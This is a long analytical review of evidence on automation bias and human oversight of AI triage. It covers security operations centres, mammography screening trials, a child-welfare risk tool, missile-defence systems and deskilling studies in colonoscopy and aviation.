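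In a real SOC, a missed attack can easily do more harm than 14 false alarms. The same behaviour would then be a mistake, even though the analysts had learned the agent's accuracy correctly and responded to it reasonably. Employers might therefore bring the threshold back down by changing how they score analysts, though the trial didn't test this. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, which is a reason to doubt that telling analysts to be careful would be enough.

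Analysts at work rarely have accurate figures for the AI's reliability, so they have to judge it from experience. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, ran a simulated triage task that included deliberately misleading alerts. They report that people who saw the AI do well early on moved towards accepting its advice almost automatically, while people who saw early errors stayed sceptical even after it improved. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation.

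This evidence is plausible but weak. Some participants were not security analysts, and the results section describes the patterns without quantifying them. Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have encountered errors early. If the pattern is real, analysts in a SOC that introduces an accurate AI may check its output most carefully in the first weeks and much less later.

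### Four months in a university SOC

Microsoft's trial covers a single session with an unfamiliar tool. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at a large American university that used an AI assistant in its daily work for much longer. Two doctoral students joined the university's SOC as junior analysts for about 14 months and built the assistant, called the Companion, around the work they saw. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the study. No vendor was selling the system, but the researchers were evaluating something they had built themselves.

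When an analyst gives the Companion a ticket (the team's record of an alert), the Companion searches the logs, looks up unfamiliar addresses and tries to find out who owns the device. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't close tickets or change anything on the network. The researchers offered it only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, to reduce the chance that somebody would miss an error. Six analysts used it on the study's 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100.

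The analysts reused at least some of the draft text in 98 of their final reports (91%), and in 35 they used it essentially word for word. This reuse alone is weak evidence about oversight, because an analyst who disagrees with a draft's conclusion can still have good reason to copy an accurate summary of the evidence. The analysts kept the verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and the recommendation on 74 (69%). On 51 tickets they added at least one image that the Companion hadn't captured, which suggests that they had often looked something up themselves. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the Companion had invented it.

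So these analysts did not approve everything, but they changed verdicts almost entirely in one direction, as the table shows. Its figures are calculated from the totals that Banstola and colleagues published.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst's verdict: harmless | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

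Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards "harmless". On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty and closed the case as harmless.

Many of these changes look sensible. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as harmless involved the same pattern of web addresses, from a service that makes a private computer reachable over the internet. The analysts knew that students use this service as well as attackers. In seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "harmless". Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the Companion and the rest judgement calls. In four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

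Deleting the uncertainty still makes later review harder. Anyone rechecking some of the closed tickets would do well to start with the doubtful ones, but the final reports no longer identify them.

The 38 tickets with a draft verdict of "harmless" are the closest equivalent to the cleared emails in Microsoft's trial. Analysts accepted all 38 verdicts. They may have been right, since attacks are rare and 38 ordinary alerts may well contain none. But the result would look the same if they had deferred to the Companion without checking. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had read the drafts were not independent judges of their accuracy.

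Banstola and colleagues nevertheless think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that analysts challenged drafts that called for action. Microsoft's trial found the same for "malicious" verdicts. Analysts have good reason to check these verdicts because they mean more work and perhaps an awkward call to somebody whose account has been disabled, whereas a "harmless" verdict lets them finish the ticket.

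The Companion became popular only after the researchers made its evidence easier to check. For the first four weeks, it summarised its searches in text, and analysts used it on only three of the study's tickets. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot shows that the language model did not invent the result.

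But a screenshot can't show that the Companion searched in the right place, and "harmless" often means only that a search found nothing. One analyst noticed that the Companion had found nothing because it had searched only one kind of log. On 12 tickets, analysts had to supply details about a device, user or message that the Companion's tools had failed to find. Catching these gaps depended on analysts knowing where else to look. Analysts sent the Companion another message after their opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets, although they may have checked other drafts without telling it.

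The three main users reported that the Companion saved them time. The researchers put the saving at 30–50%, but this is approximate because they relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long a ticket used to take. One of the three said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers didn't measure how well the analysts worked without it, before or after they started using it.

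### An industry benchmark and a survey

Vendors often cite a larger experiment, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, tested a product from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* states that the company commissioned the study. A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025) describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content, and states that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

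The study randomly assigned 148 security staff to investigate two alerts, either with Dropzone's AI system or with ordinary tools. One alert concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins. With the AI, the average investigation took 58 minutes instead of 105 for the storage alert, and 30 instead of 78 for the logins. People working without the AI wrote shorter and less complete reports on the second alert than on the first, while the AI group's reports declined less.

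The AI group was also more accurate, but published accounts give different margins. Dropzone AI reports 97% against 68% for the storage alert and 85% against 63% for the logins. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same figures for the AI group but 86% and 81% for the group without AI. By those figures, the AI group's advantage on the logins would be 4 points rather than 22.

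For oversight, it matters more that none of these accounts mentions a case in which the AI gave wrong advice. The study used alerts that had already been escalated, and analysts had to confirm a malicious finding. Good assistance apparently helps with a real problem, but the study did not test whether analysts notice an attack that the AI has cleared.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. The groups with and without AI both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although the group without AI was less accurate. The ratings therefore don't support Virtualization Review's inference that participants did not rely too much on the AI, since an analyst who wrongly accepted a "harmless" verdict might feel equally sure.

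Analysts may not want to share these decisions with a machine. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. Respondents preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and showed little desire for anything in between. The university analysts behaved somewhat similarly, tending either to use almost all of a draft or to write their own report.

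Analysts could dislike sharing an investigation with AI even if doing so catches more attacks. But most of the teams already using AI in Kohgadai's survey required a person to confirm each of its verdicts, which is a way of sharing the work. If the analysts in those teams would rather do the whole investigation themselves or leave it to the AI, their managers can't assume that they check much before approving a verdict.

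## Do hospitals and other alert-heavy services show the same pattern?

Hospitals and other alert-heavy services partly show the same pattern. Radiologists defer to wrong AI advice at least as readily as the security analysts did, and they also miss harmful cases that the AI has missed. But in the largest trial of AI triage in medicine, radiologists found more cancers with little more than half the usual reading workload. Staff on a child-welfare hotline also often overrode risk scores that a software fault had distorted.

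### Radiologists and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

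| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures exaggerate the harm that wrong advice does. The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, and right advice probably raised the scores in the middle column. A rating in a neighbouring category also counted as an error, so the last column doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but not how often this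 happens in a clinic.

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these (about ten) unaided, but only 39% (five or six) with the AI.

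That fall of 32 percentage points is close to the 29-point gap in Microsoft's phishing trial. The test was also more realistic in one respect, because the AI had really missed these cancers, whereas the errors in Microsoft's trial were planted deliberately. Experienced readers could find most of the cancers from the same images if they didn't see the AI's output first.

The AI had also wrongly marked something suspicious in 14 normal cases. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these on their own and 39% with the AI, so they raised fewer false alarms after seeing the AI's false marks. This may be because the tool marks any region that scores at least 10 out of 100, and a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something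 on it without the AI, compared with two who did so with the AI.

On the cases the AI got wrong, readers reported fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms when they used it. This looks like the stricter threshold in the phishing trial, though everyone did the unaided round first, so the order could explain some of the change. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That is a small drop compared with the fall in detection, so the eye-tracking doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking.

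Experience seems to protect people best against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. Among scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without its advice and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the result fits the Dratsch experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to accept a suggestion that overstated the danger.

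Experts can inspect a spot that the AI marks and reject it, but they have nothing to inspect when it fails to mark one. That might explain why 14 years' experience didn't protect Taib's readers. The evidence isn't consistent, though. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of junior radiology residents on breast cancers, while residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation did about as well as before. Those residents were given a risk estimate they could question, and a wrongly reassuring estimate may be easier to resist than a missing mark.

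People also defer to each other. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A fair test of AI triage therefore has to compare it with the human checking it replaces, including any deference between colleagues.

### Triage that found more cancers

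The Swedish MASAI trial made that comparison. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result.

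In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The system also labelled the riskiest 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious regions, but radiologists were supposed to examine the images before turning the marks on.

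The AI therefore never closed a case alone, but it removed the second human check from more than nine in ten examinations, keeping it where cancer was most likely. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the distribution of cancers for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
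|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,080 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | About 210 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | About 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, finding each cancer took roughly 100 hours in the lowest group and about half an hour in the highest, even with two people reading. The second radiologist's time is clearly worth more in the highest group.

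The full results favour the AI group on most measures. The table combines figures from Gommers and colleagues with those from an earlier report on the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
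| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the trial's best safety measure because they are cancers that the screening missed or that grew very quickly afterwards. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a difference of 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a margin of error from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial showed that AI-supported reading met its limit of no more than 20% extra interval cancers, but it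 didn't show that there were fewer.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused illness. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't assess breast-cancer deaths or overdiagnosis. Still, cutting workload by 44% with no sign of more missed cancers is a strong result, and a randomised trial of this size is much better evidence than the small reader studies.

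The result has appeared in more than one programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of about 463,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's programme, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI, while the reading workload fell by a third. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences could have contributed.

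Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and designed the Swedish trial to use that influence. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists stricter about reporting cancer, reducing false alarms, and that a high score would make them more willing to report it. The trial thus deliberately used the same shift in threshold that the base rate produces in laboratory searches. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that triage may also cause this shift without radiologists noticing.

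A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. The later figures on interval cancers are therefore better evidence about harmful automation bias than the unchanged false-alarm rate, which Lång and colleagues took as a sign that the scores hadn't caused any. The interval-cancer figures are reassuring about the system as a whole.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the radiologists. It had no seeded errors, so it can't show how many cancers they missed because the AI had given those cases a low score. But they didn't automatically follow its strongest warnings. Despite the instruction to recall women in the extra-high-risk group, they recalled only 39% of them.

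It is also unclear whether the radiologists became better or worse at reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so the researchers could in principle have tracked each person's unaided performance over time. The published reports give only totals for each group. Subtracting the first report's totals from the final ones suggests that the detection rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and fell from 5.1 to about 4.6 in the group without AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the system and perhaps trusting it more as biopsies confirmed its warnings. The fall without AI is only about six cancers and could easily be due to chance. Researchers have examined unaided performance more directly in colonoscopy.

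Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead to over-reliance later. Radiologists in their trial had a reason to read scans carefully because the system was new and its safety was still in question. Radiologists who start work after the system has become routine may not have that reason.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in their ordinary work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts from government records whether a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. It shows a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the case. When the predicted risk of placement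 is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

The county later discovered that workers had been seeing wrong scores because the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts the software looked up. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct scores and the ones shown. In effect, this was a test with errors planted in a live service, and nobody knew at the time that it was under way.

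Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They drew on experience and outside information to investigate cases with low scores, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the research. The security analysts found errors of this kind hardest to catch.

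The workers knew things that the score left out. They had heard the allegation or read an account of it, while the tool used only administrative records. A caller might describe a fresh injury or a child alone in the house, and the score would not reflect it. Workers could also open the records, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal histories, so they had a chance to notice if the tool had counted a family's several earlier cases as zero. They were allowed to consider matters outside the prediction, such as whether the county had just investigated the family.

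The workers' success may have other explanations. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a recalculated score is still only a prediction, so it doesn't prove which children needed help. Workers who paid little attention to the tool would also have departed from its wrong scores, because their own judgement agreed more often with the corrected ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so the workers weren't ignoring it altogether. But *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable, so some of their vigilance may have been distrust.

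The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover. People have more often rejected good advice from algorithms when the task was to predict what somebody would do. Deciding whether an email is malicious resembles diagnosis, so security analysts may be less sceptical of an algorithm's advice than the call screeners were.

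Two further studies suggest that the screeners weren't just being stubborn. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the Allegheny tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did while using it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. So people using a tool can produce smaller racial disparities than either the tool alone or people without it, though neither result measures how many children in danger the workers missed.

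### Patriot and Aegis

Two American missile-defence systems suggest how much the organisation around a machine matters. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles, help to identify them, and can either fire without further human input or leave that decision to a person.

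The Army and Navy used these similar functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, partly because ballistic missiles leave almost no time for a decision. Critics said Patriot training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is running automatically.

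During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system twice misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so the error happened even though a person had confirmed the engagement. The Defense Science Board blamed a series of human and technical failures, including problems with the system's displays, software and operating rules. Kahn and colleagues conclude that crews had learned from doctrine, training and Patriot's earlier success to react fast and trust the system.

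The Navy's approach didn't prevent disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. A culture that favours human judgement can lead people to reject correct information as well as wrong.

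This comparison of case histories can't show how much each policy changed the risk, because Kahn and colleagues give no error rates per engagement and the two services faced different threats. A Navy manual they cite as evidence of caution about Aegis's identification equipment dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster more than the training the ship's crew had received. The comparison still supports the narrower point that requiring a person to press the button doesn't ensure that anyone makes a separate judgement.

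### What separates the good cases from the bad ones

None of these studies varied one working condition at a time, so comparing them can suggest why some checks worked but can't prove it. The best-supported explanation is that people are more useful as a check on low-scored cases when they have information the AI lacks. The call screeners got such information from the allegation. Mammography offers a smaller example, because a woman may report a lump that doesn't show clearly on the images the AI scores. Among the first women in the Swedish AI group, such symptoms accounted for 26% of recalls among those with scores of 1 to 9, but under 3% among those with a score of 10.

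Different information isn't always necessary, since Taib's readers found most of the missed cancers in the same images when they worked without the AI. With the AI on the screen, they lost their independent judgement. Some screening studies have protected that independence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't lead them to dismiss a suspicious finding. A high AI score could then send the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

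Feedback has to cover missed cases too. Swedish radiologists learned from follow-up tests whether the women they recalled had cancer, but a missed cancer might not appear for two years. The cancer registry gave the programme this missing feedback, but did little for individual radiologists. Without such a record, a poor system can stay in use for a long time. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone tested it independently. In an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern. Airports address a similar lack of feedback by inserting images of known threats into baggage scans.

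Workload affects whether people have time to use what they know. Under the 1991 Navy manual, crews were to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact, but assume it was an enemy if time was short. More warnings take longer to check even in breast screening, where Taib's readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with at least four AI marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, according to AuntMinnie. In the Swedish trial, AI reduced the total amount of reading, so its extra marks didn't simply add to a full workload. An organisation that uses the time saved to increase each person's quota may not get the same result.

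People also need real authority to disagree. The Patriot crews had that authority formally, but their training and the time available gave them little chance to use it. Swedish radiologists declined to recall most of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite their instructions, and Allegheny's screeners went against scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. In both services, the rules put the burden on anyone who wanted to close a case the machine had rated high-risk. The rules didn't encourage a second look at low-scoring cases, and the screeners who took one did so because of something the score had left out.

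## Do people lose the skill to check when AI does the routine work?

Some people probably lose the skill, but researchers have measured this directly only a few times, and the results conflict. There is stronger evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them than that experienced people lose skills they already have.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that people will lose this skill is much older than AI triage. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised it about industrial plants and aircraft where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to monitor them and step in when something failed.

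Bainbridge argued that people keep a skill by using it, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again by the time it fails. The job is also hardest then, because a plant usually needs a person to take over when something has gone wrong. Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. A classroom course can't replace that experience.

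Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had run them by hand before monitoring them. The next generation of operators would not have those skills. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training because it gives operators the least practice.

Bainbridge offered few measurements of how fast skills fade. If the argument is right, skilled people should get worse and newcomers should never become skilled. These are separate predictions, so a study of one group doesn't settle the question for the other.

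Analysts who investigate only the alerts flagged by AI triage see attacks more often than before and might get better at recognising them. But they lose practice with harmless alerts, which teach them what normal activity looks like in their organisation. In the university SOC, analysts could close many of the Companion's "uncertain" tickets because they already knew that students used a particular web service. An analyst who had never worked through such tickets might not have known that.

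### A fall in detection in Poland

The most direct tests of whether skilled people lose their skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the live video. The endoscopist still examines the whole bowel, so this AI removes much less practice than one that closes most of the cases in a queue.

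The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the endoscopist missed, so a fall in the rate can mean that endoscopists overlooked more adenomas or that fewer patients had any.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was installed with those done on days without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

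Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they began using AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when they worked without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The results with AI make a simple loss of skill harder to believe. In the same later months, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the old unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If endoscopists had only become worse at searching without AI, their results with it should have been at least as good as the old unaided rate. Either they had become worse even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

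Differences between the patients may explain some of the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later unaided group included more men, who have more adenomas, but its median age was 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they split age into only two groups, at 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) thinks that some distortion from patient differences probably remains, and adds that the study did not record withdrawal times, which measure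 how long endoscopists spent looking.

The details of the fall don't point clearly to lost skill either. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy did not change. Endoscopists who searched less thoroughly would probably also have found fewer adenomas in each affected patient, but that average stayed at 1.9. The margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so this is only a hint. About two-thirds of the fall came from five endoscopists, the only women in the group, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The other 14 went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres that started highest and fell furthest.

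Even if the endoscopists did find a smaller share of the adenomas, it would still be unclear whether they had lost a skill. A few months of using AI seems unlikely to erode skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that endoscopists this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months, which is why they say the passage of time alone can't explain the fall. On average, each endoscopist performed only about 39 of the AI-assisted colonoscopies in the analysis, though they had also used the AI during a familiarisation period.

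A change in attention could happen that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking polyps. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists get less practice at the part of the task that the tool handles and move their attention to other parts. A habit of looking less might disappear after a few days without AI, whereas a lost ability would need retraining. The study's results can't distinguish the two, because it measured what endoscopists found in routine work and didn't test how well they could do at their best.

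Sánchez describes a trial in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have lowered the endoscopists' unaided results in such trials, which would exaggerate the benefit. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists working unaided in each trial had used AI before.

### No clear fall in Norway

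*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

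| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later unaided work | On AI-off days, with AI still in use on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp that the endoscopist judged to be 5 mm or larger |
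| Unaided detection | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding something after exposure to AI with the odds before it, so 1 means no change and 0.69 means the odds fell by 31%. An interval that includes 1, like the Norwegian one, means the data are compatible with no change.

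The Norwegian results are also compatible with a modest loss. The six experienced endoscopists are the fairest comparison with the Polish group, and their odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). From their baseline of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 3 or 4 points can't be excluded. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other.

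The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different outcomes. In Poland, detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, so any decline was probably in smaller ones. The Norwegian measure excludes everything under 5 mm, so it would miss part of such a decline. It also depends on endoscopists' own size estimates, so an endoscopist who started rounding 4 mm up to 5 mm would appear to improve.

Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics only where a simpler analysis suggested an effect, so they did not adjust the comparison before and after AI. This matters most for the inexperienced endoscopists. By the last phase, their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make polyps more likely. These endoscopists had also gained about 17 months of practice since the first phase. Both the change in patients and the added practice could have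 hidden a loss of skill caused by AI, and there was no group working without AI to show how much the endoscopists would have improved anyway.

Their raw detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this is not evidence of a gain. Three of the seven endoscopists performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had relatively low detection rates from the start. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03.

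Pedersen and colleagues think the results may conflict because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect could therefore be real but temporary. That would fit the idea that AI changes how carefully people look more than what they are able to see.

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may never have relied on the AI. Their detection rate was 28.3% before they had it and 26.7% while they used it, even though they performed about 180 AI-assisted colonoscopies each. Pedersen and colleagues report that some endoscopists found the system's sound signal disturbing, and suggest that the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use the tool effectively. People who ignore the AI still do the whole task themselves, so the study may offer little evidence about people who depend on it. The AI clearly did help the inexperienced endoscopists,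 who found polyps in 39.5% of patients while using it. They are the better test of dependence, but they are also the group in which learning is most likely to hide a loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on the explanation based on timing. The study covers three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The endoscopists (53, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) alternated between working with and without AI, as in Poland. Their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

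That study was not randomised, and over three years endoscopists could have improved for other reasons. The patients were also imperfectly matched. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group examined with AI. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. It also concludes that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have varied too much to allow a definite answer.

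Together, these studies make it unlikely that using a detection aid for a few months causes a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists. A smaller loss, or a temporary one while people keep switching between AI and unaided work, is still plausible. None of the studies covers a setup where the AI removes most cases and people stop examining them.

### Pilots lose some skills faster than others

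Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and research on them suggests that some skills survive lack of practice better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually handled by the automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

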